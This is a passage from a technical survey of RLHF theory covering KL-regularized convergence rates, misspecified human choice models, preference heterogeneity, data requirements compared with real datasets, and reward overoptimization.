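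The bound on true reward shrinks more slowly with n, even when the learned policy is compared with the ideal regularized policy. The paper on multiple reference models bounds the regularized loss at order 1/n, but it bounds the difference in true reward between these two policies at order 1/√n. This is because true reward changes linearly with the error, as the last column of the table above shows. The constants are also large. For rewards between 0 and 1, the 1/n bound includes a factor of about 7,000, which is then multiplied by η, the coverage coefficient and the log of the number of candidate rewards.

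### Several reference policies

A developer may have several good models to stay close to, such as one trained for conversation and one for code. Let the penalty be a weighted average of KL divergences from reference policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m$, with weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to 1. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives the exact solution:

$$\pi(a|s)\ \propto\ \Big(\prod_{i=1}^m \pi_i(a|s)^{\alpha_i}\Big)\exp(\eta\,r(s,a)).$$

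The weighted average of the divergences from the reference policies equals the divergence from a single policy, their normalized geometric mean, plus a term that does not depend on π. The quadratic identity and its fast rate therefore still hold.

A geometric mean of reference policies gives high probability only to responses that are likely under all of them. If two equally weighted references give a response probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, the geometric mean before normalization is 0.022, while the ordinary average is 0.25. If either reference gives a response zero probability, the trained policy can never produce it. The theorem also assumes that the compared responses are sampled from the geometric mean. This is hard to do when the references are language models, because taking the geometric mean of their next-token probabilities and renormalizing at each step produces a different distribution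 over whole responses.

The "forward" penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, reverses the arguments of the divergence and replaces the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean. The trained policy must then keep some probability on everything that any reference could produce. The 2025 paper proved only a 1/√n rate for this penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) has since proved that a sample size of order 1/ε is enough when there is a single reference policy and the data cover the ideal policy.

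### Error from a limited set of prompts

A policy trained on a limited set of prompts may do worse on new ones even if its reward model is exact. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) isolate this error in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They assume that the true reward is available and linear, so their analysis uses no human choices and n counts prompts. The analysis relies on algorithmic stability, which means that replacing one training prompt hardly changes the objective on any prompt. When this holds, performance on the training prompts is a reliable guide to performance on new ones.

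Their main assumption is that the part of any response's features that the training prompts leave uncovered has length at most $\nu_n$, which shrinks like 1/n. They conclude that the regularized loss of the best policy on the training prompts is of order 1/√n, with no explicit dependence on d.

The quadratic identity gives a much stronger result under the same assumption. At the optimum for the training prompts, the weight error changes rewards only in directions that those prompts don't cover. If the true reward's weights are capped at B and the learned reward's at 3B, as in the paper's analysis, the reward error is at most $4B\nu_n$. With the paper's choice of η = 1, the loss is then at most $8B^2\nu_n^2$, which is of order 1/n². The paper's rate is slower because its analysis bounds how far average performance on the training prompts strays from its expected value, a fluctuation that largely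 cancels when comparing two policies.

Li, Yi and colleagues also cover policies that have not reached the optimum. After T steps of gradient ascent, their bound has an extra term of order $T^{-1/4}$, or $T^{-1/8}$ if each step uses a single random prompt. Reducing this term to 1/√n takes n² or n⁴ steps, respectively. With n = 10,000 prompts, that is 10⁸ or 10¹⁶ steps, so the theorem doesn't explain why much shorter training works.

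### Exploring while the policy learns

In online learning, the usual measure is total regret, the sum of the losses over T rounds. Without a penalty, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √T. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a bound of order log T for regularized regret. Its method is optimistic, meaning it raises its reward estimates where they are uncertain. If the fitted reward is never below the true one, the average of e² along the path of policies is largest at the learned policy, which now generates the data. Coverage therefore improves as training proceeds.

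Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, worked out how regularized regret depends on η for M responses without prompts. For η below √(T/M), it is at most of order ηM log²T, and they proved a lower bound of order ηM log T. For larger η, it is about √(MT), as it is without a penalty. They caution that an algorithm with logarithmic regularized regret may not have the best ordinary regret.

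Both results assume that the learner observes noisy rewards. With preferences, the learner also has to choose which responses to compare, and a poor choice can delay learning for a long time. Li and Yan analyze an optimistic method that compares two responses from the current policy. In their example, one response has reward 1, two others have reward 0, and the reference policy is uniform. If the first comparison leaves out the good response, the method learns nothing about how that response compares with the others. It then optimistically assumes that one of the others is far better, and keeps comparing the two zero-reward responses. With probability at least 16%, its regularized loss is at least ½ in every later round up to round $\tfrac12\exp(\eta R)$, where R is the assumed cap on rewards. For ηR = 10, this is about round 11,000.

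Always comparing the current policy with the reference policy runs into the problem that SE-POPO avoids, a weak opponent that loses nearly every time. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that the opponent improves as training proceeds. They prove that regularized regret is at most of order

$$T^{(\eta+1)/(2\eta+1)},$$

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of responses and the reward range. There is also a factor for how much the reference policy favors responses that people clearly disprefer.

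This rate gets worse as the penalty gets stronger, the opposite of the fast-rate results. The exponent of T rises from 0.505 at η = 50, the weaker penalty, to 0.667 at η = 1. Wu and colleagues' logarithmic bound for online preferences grows more slowly with T but contains a factor of $e^{2\eta}$, which is about 7 at η = 1 and about 10⁴³ at η = 50. Their bound is far better under a strong penalty, while Li and Yan's is the useful one at the penalty strengths reported for InstructGPT. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factor necessarily makes the regret grow faster with T, but they have not proved it. Their theorem also covers only a single prompt.

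### Top choices and rankings under a penalty

None of these results covers questions with K above 2. The theorems on preference data assume pairwise comparisons, and the rest assume observed rewards. Several of these papers use the letter K, but for the number of reference policies or available responses.

The quadratic identity holds however the developer fits the reward, so one can combine it with the earlier information calculation. When rewards are nearly equal, a full ranking of nine responses gives about as much information as 12 pairwise comparisons. Replacing each comparison with such a ranking would divide both the squared reward error and the regularized loss by about 12. The bound for a greedy policy would improve only by the square root of 12, or about 3.5. A top choice gives at most as much information as two comparisons, so it could at best halve the regularized loss. These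 figures assume many questions and good coverage. Proving them would require a K-wise estimation bound that improves with K, which Theorem 4.1 of Zhu and colleagues does not provide.

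## What happens when people do not choose as the model assumes?

Every rate so far assumes that people choose by the Plackett-Luce model and that the true reward belongs to the class the developer fits, usually linear functions of d known features. If either assumption is false, the fitted reward still converges as the developer collects more choices, but it converges to the wrong reward.

"True reward" must also now mean the reward that the developer wants the policy to maximize. It can no longer mean the reward that generated the choices, because no reward in the model could have generated them.

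### The error that more choices cannot remove

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry fitting minimizes the average KL divergence between people's actual choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. If some reward in the class matches all the actual probabilities, the fit converges to it. Otherwise it converges to the closest match, which depends on the weights.

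Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time, B to C 75% of the time, and C to A 75% of the time. No rewards can produce this cycle. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the fit gives A, B and C the same reward. If they only compare A with B and B with C, the fit puts A 1.10 above B and B 1.10 above C. It predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, although C wins 75% of the time. If the model were correct, the choice of pairs would affect only how fast the fit converges, provided the pairs connect all the responses.

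For a linear reward, a small change to the proof of Lemma 3.1 separates the two kinds of error. Let $b_i$ be the actual probability that people pick the first response in question i, minus the probability that the model gives under the true weights θ*. Let $\bar b$ be the root-mean-square of the $b_i$. The gradient at θ* now contains a systematic part as well as noise, and by Cauchy-Schwarz this part adds at most $\bar b\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D}$ to the slope. With λ = 0, the result is

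$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D} \le \frac{G+\bar b}{\kappa}.$$

The noise G shrinks like √(d/n), but $\bar b$ does not shrink as n grows. In the earlier example with 100 features and LB = 1, suppose the model's choice probabilities are typically off by two percentage points. The bound on the root-mean-square error then never falls below 0.02/0.105, or about 0.19. By the large-sample formula, 26,000 comparisons reduce the estimation error to that size, and further comparisons improve the bound very little.

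The bias then enters the policy bounds like any other reward error. In the example with four candidate responses, where the coverage factor is 2.4, the bound on the greedy policy's loss cannot fall below 0.47. Under a KL penalty with η = 1, the quadratic bound on the regularized loss levels off at 0.067. Halving the error in the choice model would halve the first limit and quarter the second. These limits are worst cases, and many biases do less harm because they don't change which response ranks first.

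In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of choice probabilities so that no reward could match them, while keeping the best-fitting reward the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the average error in predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points with the original probabilities, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 with the altered ones. The fitted rewards approached the best-fitting reward in both cases, so a developer who checked only whether the rewards had stopped changing would have missed the mismatch.

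They also show that the Bradley-Terry model is sure to hold if the winning and losing responses to each prompt are statistically independent, as when a developer draws winners from a good source and losers from a bad one. The fitted reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the good source and its probability under the bad one. If someone instead writes each winner by editing the loser, the two responses are strongly dependent, and the model may not fit the data.

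### A response that appears twice

When people choose among more than two responses, duplicates can bias the learned reward. Suppose people like responses A and B equally, and a question shows A once and B twice. If people first decide between A and B, and those who want B pick either copy at random, A gets 50% of the choices and each copy of B gets 25%. The Plackett-Luce model attributes this two-to-one ratio to a reward gap of ln 2, so it puts A's reward about 0.69 above B's. Pairwise comparisons between A and B would show no gap.

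This example violates the model's assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives, also called Luce's axiom, under which the odds between two items do not depend on what else is on offer. The odds of A against one copy of B are 1 to 1 when only those two are offered, but 2 to 1 when a second copy of B is added. Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem, after a traveler who chooses between a car and two buses that differ only in color. In Thurstone's terms, a person who overrates one copy also overrates the other, so their random errors are not independent.

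Full rankings of the same three responses produce a different error. Suppose half of the people rank A above both copies and the other half rank it below both. The table shows the fitted reward gap with unlimited data.

| Data and fitting method | Fitted reward of A minus that of B |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | 0 |
| Top choices among three | +0.69 |
| Rankings of three, full likelihood | −0.25 |
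| Rankings of three, rank-breaking | 0 |

When people rank A with two copies of B, the full likelihood favors B. Anyone who puts one copy of B first puts the other second, and the model treats this as two independent wins over A. Rank-breaking avoids the error because A comes before each copy in exactly half of the rankings. It converges to the same reward as separate pairwise comparisons whenever people order each pair in a ranking as they would if shown only that pair. This advantage may well matter more than the 6 to 12% of information that rank-breaking wastes.

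The error in top choices can change the policy. When B appears m times, the fit raises A by ln m relative to B. If B is better by 0.5 and appears twice, the fit puts A ahead by 0.19, so the greedy policy chooses A and loses 0.5. If eight of nine responses are near-copies, the greedy policy can lose almost ln 8, or 2.1. When several samples from a language model say the same thing, they split people's choices, as similar candidates split a vote, and the fitted reward favors the unusual sample. A developer can remove near-copies before asking people to choose, or collect rankings and break them into pairs.

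### When the reward class is too small

Even if people follow the choice model exactly, the reward class may not contain the true reward, which causes approximation error. Suppose the true rewards of a short, a medium and a long answer are 0, 1 and 0.6, but the reward model must be linear in length, so it can never rank the medium answer first. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted slope is 0.29 per step in length, so the policy picks the long answer and loses 0.4. If they compare only medium and long answers, the slope is −0.4, so the policy picks the short answer and loses 1.

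Adding the square of the length as a feature would fix this. But every added feature raises d, which increases the number of choices needed for a given estimation error. A small class can therefore give a better policy than a larger one until choices are plentiful.

Pairwise fitting completely removes one kind of approximation error. *Pointwise or Pairwise* considers data in which every response has a numerical score, so a developer can fit either the scores or the differences between scores for the same prompt. If the true reward is a function the model can represent plus an arbitrary amount that depends only on the prompt, that amount can badly distort a fit to the scores, but it cancels in every difference.

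For example, suppose an easy prompt has answers of length 1 and 2 with scores of 8 and 9, and a hard prompt has answers of length 4 and 5 with scores of 2 and 3. Within each prompt, one extra unit of length adds one point. But a straight line fitted to all four scores has a slope of −1.7, because the hard prompt has long answers and low scores. A policy trained on that line would pick the worse answer to each prompt. Fitting the difference in scores within each prompt gives the correct slope of 1.

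For a finite class of reward functions, the paper's error bound for fitting scores includes twice the approximation error, which more data cannot remove, while the bound for fitting differences has no such term. For linear rewards, neither method is always better. Fitting scores can do better when the class is adequate and few prompts have responses of clearly different quality, because it also learns from differences between prompts. In simulations without any prompt-specific shift, fitting scores had lower regret in every run whose data included any comparisons between good and bad actions. As the shift grew, fitting differences became the better method.

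A test on real text compared the two methods using 1,000 prompts, linear reward models on a language model's internal features, and scores from three existing reward models. With at least 64 scored responses per training prompt, fitting differences gave lower regret for all three, and with 512 it reduced regret by 10 to 24%. Human choices among responses to the same prompt have this advantage automatically. But fitting differences does not help in the example with three lengths, where the class is wrong about how responses to the same prompt compare.

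### How wrong can the model of people be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model of people always leads to a nearly correct reward. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's actions, and measure reward error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

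Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to any problem with continuous actions. For any ε above zero, there is a possible human whose behavior has a KL divergence of less than ε from the assumed model in every state and for every reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameter exceeds half of its largest possible value. They construct this human by making exactly the actions in the dataset much more likely if the reward parameter has a certain value. Each change covers such a narrow range of actions that the overall behavior hardly differs. They consider this case unlikely in practice, because the human's deviations from the model would have to match the particular dataset.

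A choice among K responses has no such narrow ranges to exploit, but small errors can still cause large losses when rewards are far apart. Suppose a labeler clicks at random on 1% of pairwise questions. No choice probability changes by more than half a percentage point. A reward gap of 3 shrinks only to 2.90, but a gap of 10 shrinks to 5.28, because the labeler now picks the much worse response far more often than the model predicts. Now suppose a serious factual error costs 10 and each of two improvements in style is worth 3, and people have judged each of these separately. A response with the error and both improvements is truly 4 worse than one with none of them, but the fitted reward puts it 0.52 ahead. The greedy policy therefore chooses the response with the error and loses 4 in true reward.

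Hong and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature at least c, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the parameter inferred with the assumed model $\tilde\pi$, and π* is the person's real behavior under the true reward. The squared error is at most proportional to the divergence, so the error grows at most like the square root of the divergence. The bound $\bar b/\kappa$ also grows at most like the square root of the average divergence, since $\bar b$ is at most the square root of half that average.

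Taken literally, the concavity condition requires every action in every state to curve the likelihood in all directions. A single pairwise comparison curves it in only one, so the condition fails when there is more than one feature. A reward model only needs enough curvature on average over the data. For a linear reward, c then becomes κ times the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance, so good coverage and a moderate reward range protect against bias as well as noise. In the example with careless clicks, κ is 0.000045 at a gap of 10, which allows a very large error.

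The experiments each had one unknown reward parameter. In three small grid worlds, this was the reward for reaching a goal, and simulated people either underestimated how often their moves went astray or cared too little about the future. In the game Lunar Lander, it was the position of the landing pad, and simulated people either misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning to play. The reward error grew at most in proportion to the policy divergence.

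Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten real players, who often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The reward error fell steadily as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the players' actual behavior. These results are encouraging for the use of better models of people, but with a single parameter there are few ways for a bias to be mistaken for a different reward.

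Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that the distance between reward parameters is a poor guide to how much the resulting policies differ, so they use a STARC distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

Provably, no continuous model of behavior guarantees a small STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards when people deviate slightly from the model. For example, with only two responses, A and B, people who follow the model pick A 50.25% of the time if it is 0.01 better than B, and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 worse. A bias of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred ranking and produce the largest possible distance, although the resulting policy loses only 0.01 in reward.

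Their results about long-term behavior are harder to dismiss. Suppose a person plans with discount factor γ₁ and the algorithm assumes γ₂. Potential shaping with γ₁ leaves the person's behavior unchanged, but

$$\gamma_1\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) = \big[\gamma_2\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,\Phi(s').$$

The bracket is harmless under γ₂, but the last term is a real change in reward. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so the last term can outweigh everything else, even if the discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98. Skalse and Abate prove that any mismatch between the two discount factors, or any error about how actions lead to new states, can lead to a STARC distance of at least 0.5, about the distance between two unrelated rewards. By contrast, a wrong temperature only rescales the reward, which is harmless unless training includes a KL penalty.

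Both papers show that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model of people can make the inferred reward very inaccurate. In both, a guarantee against this requires that very different rewards lead to visibly different behavior. Strong concavity is one way to ensure this, and Hong and colleagues expect many natural biases to satisfy it. Skalse and Abate instead let the reward be any function of states and actions, which makes it easy to find different rewards that produce similar behavior. They acknowledge that restricting the class of rewards might avoid some of their negative results.

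The results on discounting and dynamics do not apply to a language model that answers one prompt at a time, but they are relevant when people judge an agent that takes many steps.

### Judging by regret or long-run value

The standard model assumes that people comparing two short clips of an agent add up the rewards within each clip. They may instead judge which clip shows better decisions. Suppose the robot in the first clip earns nothing but ends up next to a goal worth 10, while the robot in the second earns 1 and ends up stuck. The standard model predicts that a person prefers the second clip 73% of the time, but most people would choose the first.

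In regret-based models, people prefer the clip that loses less value compared with the best possible behavior. Forward-looking models add the long-run value of the final state to the rewards in the clip. The two kinds of model make the same predictions if the clips start in the same state and each action's outcome is certain. In that case, a clip's regret is the best value available at the start, which is the same for both clips, minus the sum of the rewards earned and the value still available at the end.

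Suppose people judge by regret, but the developer fits a reward with the standard model. Writing V*(s) for the best long-run value available from state s, the fit then converges to

$$R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')-V^*(s),$$

which is potential shaping with Φ = V*. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, and the mistake is harmless as long as the agent stays in the environment that people had in mind. If the environment changes, the old values remain built into the fitted reward. A robot would still receive credit for moving towards a shortcut that has since closed. A different discount factor causes the same kind of trouble, through the leftover term in the previous equation.

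### People with different preferences

A single reward model also fails when people disagree for lasting reasons. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit and 30% prefer B to A by 3. If one person's unit counts the same as another's, B is better by 0.2 on average. But people pick A 52.6% of the time, so the fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.10. Someone who strongly prefers B gets at most one vote per question, just like someone who slightly prefers A. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same distortion, in which weak preferences have too much influence relative to strong ones, and proposes a different way to combine people's choices.

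*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that no fitting method can recover the average reward from anonymous pairwise choices. A population with divided preferences can produce the same data as one in which everyone slightly prefers A, even if their average rewards differ. The paper also finds that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, produces a policy that ranks responses by their Borda count. This is essentially how often a random person would prefer a response to a random alternative. A developer may find that a reasonable goal, but it differs from maximizing average reward.

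Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) explain in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that three different situations can produce identical data when choices are anonymous. An even split on a question could mean that everyone is undecided and answers at random, that half of the people firmly prefer one response and half the other, or that nobody has a preference and the interface forces them to pick. A developer might want to average out the noise in the first case, personalize the model in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

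Two changes to data collection separate these cases. The first is to ask the same person the same question twice, which measures lasting disagreement between people. With answers coded as +1 and −1, let τ be the variance between people in their average answers. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two different people disagree exceeds the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves by exactly τ/2. If those rates are 50% and 20%, τ is 0.6. This result assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on remembering the first. People who try to be consistent would make disagreement look more lasting than it is. The second change is to let people abstain, which measures how many have no preference.

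Measuring both for every question would take a very large number of answers. By their bound, classifying one question with 95% confidence when its values are 0.1 away from the decision thresholds takes about 61,000 ordinary answers, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 answers with the option to abstain. In their simulations, which used wider margins, 512 ordinary answers and a few dozen repeated pairs and abstention answers per question worked well. Since many prompts in preference data have only one answer, a developer would have to pool similar prompts.

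### What a third option reveals

Having people choose among three or more responses can reveal differences between them that pairwise choices cannot, even if each person answers only once. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers a population in which half of the people have reward weights β and half have −β. Every pair of responses then splits 50/50, so no number of pairwise choices can distinguish this population from an indifferent one.

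Offering a third option makes it possible to tell a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose the only feature is length, and people choose among a short, a medium and a long answer with feature values −1, 0 and 1. The medium answer gets 12% of the choices if half of the people have weight 2 and half have weight −2, but 33% if everyone is indifferent.

Small feature differences show what each format measures. Let β vary across people, and let z be the size of the feature difference. The probability of choosing the longer of two answers, and that of choosing the middle one of three, are

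$$P_{\text{pair}}=\frac12+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\beta]\,z}{4}-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\beta^3]\,z^3}{48}+\dots,\qquad P_{\text{middle}}=\frac13-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\beta^2]\,z^2}{9}+\dots$$

Choice probabilities for pairs depend only on odd powers of β, so pairwise choices give no information about the variance of people's tastes. The middle option's share of choices does, because choices across the population as a whole violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The same kind of violation distorted the fit in the example with two copies of B. These violations bias a model with one reward, but they provide useful evidence for fitting a model with several.

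The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from a 2012 econometrics paper, states that choices among at least three options identify the whole distribution of β. It requires that rewards are linear, tastes are independent of which responses people see, features vary freely in every direction around zero, and the distribution of tastes does not have extremely heavy tails. The theorem assumes infinitely many people and gives no convergence rate, so we can't use it to work out how many choices are enough. Pairs can also work if each person answers many of them and each person's comparisons cover all d feature directions.

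Chidambaram and colleagues developed EM-DPO to use this result. The method estimates the probability that each person belongs to each of several types, trains one language model per type with people weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. They tested it on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user chose once, from either two or three phrases. The table shows how accurately the best-matching model predicted each type's preferences.

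| Training method | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of type 1) | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped both opposed types, as the theory predicts, but the results stayed far below those with known types. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in a choice among three, which would help even if everyone agreed. Combining the models into a single policy designed to keep the largest regret of any group small gave a largest regret of 3.44, compared with 4.14 for one model trained on everyone.

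Three options may not be enough to identify the types when the model has no features and each type has a separate reward for every item. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that full rankings of m items cannot always identify k types if k is at least (m+1)/2, so two types need rankings of at least four items and three types need at least six. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that choices from sets of four items and from the smaller sets within them can identify two types. Three options are enough for the linear model because the same weights β apply to every question, so the many different questions provide the missing information.

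*MoPLEx* (2026) applies the limit on rankings to the training of language models. In its simulations, methods that used only pairwise comparisons sorted people into three or four types no better than random guessing. A developer who expects several distinct groups therefore has a reason to collect longer rankings, apart from how many pairwise comparisons each ranking is worth.

Sometimes one person's objectives conflict, as when one car journey is faster and the other is safer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people answer that two options are incomparable. It replaces the single reward with one reward per objective and extends the Bradley-Terry model to four answers: better, worse, equal and incomparable. In this model, the probability of "incomparable" rises as the objectives conflict more.

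The richer answers make fitting harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, the negative log-likelihood of any model that treats conflicts sensibly is not convex in the reward differences. Standard training may therefore stop at a solution that is not the best fit. Their error bound includes a term for this, which does not vanish as people make more comparisons.

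## Do the guarantees describe the training of real language models?

Taken literally, the guarantees ask for far more human choices than public preference datasets usually contain. Suppose the reward has 4,096 features, LB is 1, and the developer wants 95% confidence of losing at most 0.1. With the unspecified constant C and the coverage factor Λ both set to 1 for illustration, the end-to-end bound of Zhu and colleagues gives

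$$n = \frac{4096+\log 20}{0.1966^2\times 0.1^2} \approx 10.6\text{ million comparisons.}$$

Raising LB to 5 multiplies this by about 875, to 9.3 billion. Both figures use the κ stated in Lemma 3.1, which is correct only if all rewards lie in an interval of width LB. With the κ from the proof, the figures become 37 million and about 200 trillion.

Actual datasets are much smaller. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained their main evaluator on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes deciding which story won. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew their prompts from the Arena 140K dataset, which has about 140,000 human preferences. Companies rarely publish the size of their collections. Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference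 data along with the methods for collecting it.

With 140,000 comparisons, the same formula guarantees a loss of at most 0.87. This is only slightly below the maximum possible loss, which is 1 because the rewards lie in an interval of width 1. With 21,000 comparisons, the bound is 2.25, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds that maximum.

### Why the formula is not a forecast

Developers train useful models on datasets of this size, so the formula must be far too cautious for typical cases. The unknown constant is probably not the main reason, because the explicit version by Guoxi Chen and colleagues raises 10.6 million only to about 11.3 million if the data cover every direction. Coverage matters more, because n grows with Λ². A Λ of 2.4, as in the earlier example with four candidate responses, would multiply n by about six.

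Other corrections lower the number of comparisons required. The bound assigns every comparison the curvature of the most lopsided one. If most compared responses have similar rewards, the large-sample formula gives 1.6 million comparisons. If they also differ along only about 100 combinations of features, it gives 40,000. Both assumptions are optimistic guesses, and together they reduce the answer by a factor of about 265. Developers can't use the formula to decide how much data to buy, because its result depends so heavily on quantities nobody has measured.

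The theorems also hold the features fixed and assume that the developer finds the exact maximum likelihood estimate, whereas Aouad and colleagues updated every parameter of their reward models and stopped after one pass over the data. One pass became the usual practice because InstructGPT's developers had found that the reward model's test loss could worsen after the first pass. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) later found in *RewardBench 2* that more than one pass can help.

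In the formula, a larger network's extra features only raise the number of comparisons needed. In practice, a larger judge can produce a better policy. Raychev and colleagues trained judges of several sizes on labels from their main evaluator, then used each judge to train a four-billion-parameter policy. Among judges that answered without reasoning first, the policy's peak rating rose from 1,488 with a four-billion-parameter judge to 1,549 with eight billion and 1,719 with fourteen billion. A larger pretrained network presumably starts with more useful features, a benefit the formula leaves out.

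Some recent reward models have the form that the theory assumes. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a linear Plackett-Luce reward to rankings, using features that describe how well each response meets a rubric. For two of three model families, this reward agreed with neural reward models about as closely as the neural models agreed with one another. That suggests a linear reward can be adequate with well-chosen features. Agreement doesn't prove that any of the models is right, since they may all share a flaw, such as rewarding flattery.

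### How developers use rankings

InstructGPT's developers split each ranking of four to nine responses into pairs. According to Lambert, shuffling these pairs into the dataset as separate examples made the reward model overfit, because pairs from one prompt are highly correlated. The developers therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses.

Averaging gives every prompt the same weight, whatever the length of its ranking. By the earlier calculation, a ranking of nine split into pairs carries as much information as 10.8 comparisons, and a ranking of four as much as 3.6, so the longer ranking should get three times the weight. When the two lengths are equally common, equal weights waste about a quarter of the information. It may have been reasonable to accept that loss to reduce overfitting.

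Starling, an early family of open models trained with RLHF, instead used a K-wise loss based on the Plackett-Luce model. Lambert, whose account runs to November 2026, still treats the pairwise loss as the default and finds that none of the many modifications has become an agreed best practice.

Developers who have several responses per prompt may still keep only one pair. UltraFeedback, the first prominent preference dataset labeled by AI, led to a common recipe that pairs the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. If the ratings follow the Plackett-Luce model, such a pair still follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the recipe adds no bias. But it keeps only one comparison's worth of information, while a full ranking of four responses contains 3.83 comparisons' worth.

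### Does a larger K train a better policy?

Theory predicts a clear gain from longer rankings. In Lee and colleagues' experiment on the Nectar dataset, suboptimality did fall as the ranking length K rose, but the rankings were simulated from the assumed model.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tested the idea on a simulated robot arm with labels from a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images as well as text. In each query, the model ranked two to five camera images by how close the robot was to finishing its task. Every method in the table made 728 queries per run, except the one with access to the simulator's true reward. The figures are average success rates over five runs.

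| Images per query and fitting method | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, pairwise | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| 3, full likelihood | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| 3, split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| 4, full likelihood | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| 4, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| 5, full likelihood | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| 5, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| True reward, no labels | 86% | 100% | 88% |

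If the labels followed the Plackett-Luce model with nearly equal rewards, 728 rankings of five would be worth about 3,950 pairwise comparisons, but there is no sign of such a gain. Little gain was possible on the drawer task, because training on the true reward works no better than training on a reward learned from pairs. On the other two tasks, the learned rewards do much worse than the true one, so better rewards should have helped. The gain may be missing because the labeling model made systematic mistakes, which more information from the same model would not remove. Katkuri and colleagues also note that larger sets may contain images too similar to rank reliably.

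The comparison between fitting methods is inconclusive. The largest gap, 26% against 7% on the button task, had a p-value of 0.045 before correction for multiple tests and 0.405 after. For rankings of five, the full likelihood has in theory only a 9% advantage in information, which five runs per method could not detect. On the door task, the standard errors ranged from 13 to 22 percentage points.

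For this robot, the number of queries seems to have mattered more than their length. With 182 rankings of three instead of 728, success at opening the drawer fell from 74% to 49% under the full likelihood, and one of the five runs never succeeded. It is unknown whether the same is true when people rank a language model's responses, since the experiment used neither that kind of label nor that kind of task.

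### Overoptimization and coverage

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as a policy is optimized more strongly for a fitted reward. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people so they could check the true reward at every stage. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, the gold reward first rose like the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then leveled off or fell. The fall is called overoptimization. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, but found its effect harder to describe than the effect of the reward model's size.

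In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) attribute the fall to some responses being compared far less often than others. In their example, a simpler version of the earlier four-response problem, response A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have 0. People compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. If C wins that comparison, its fitted reward would be infinite without a cap.

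The table extends this example to a case where a cap leaves fitted rewards of 1, 0 and 3 for A, B and C, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 50%, 49.9% and 0.1%. A larger η means a weaker penalty.

| η | KL from the reference | Fitted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 1.84 | 0.54 |
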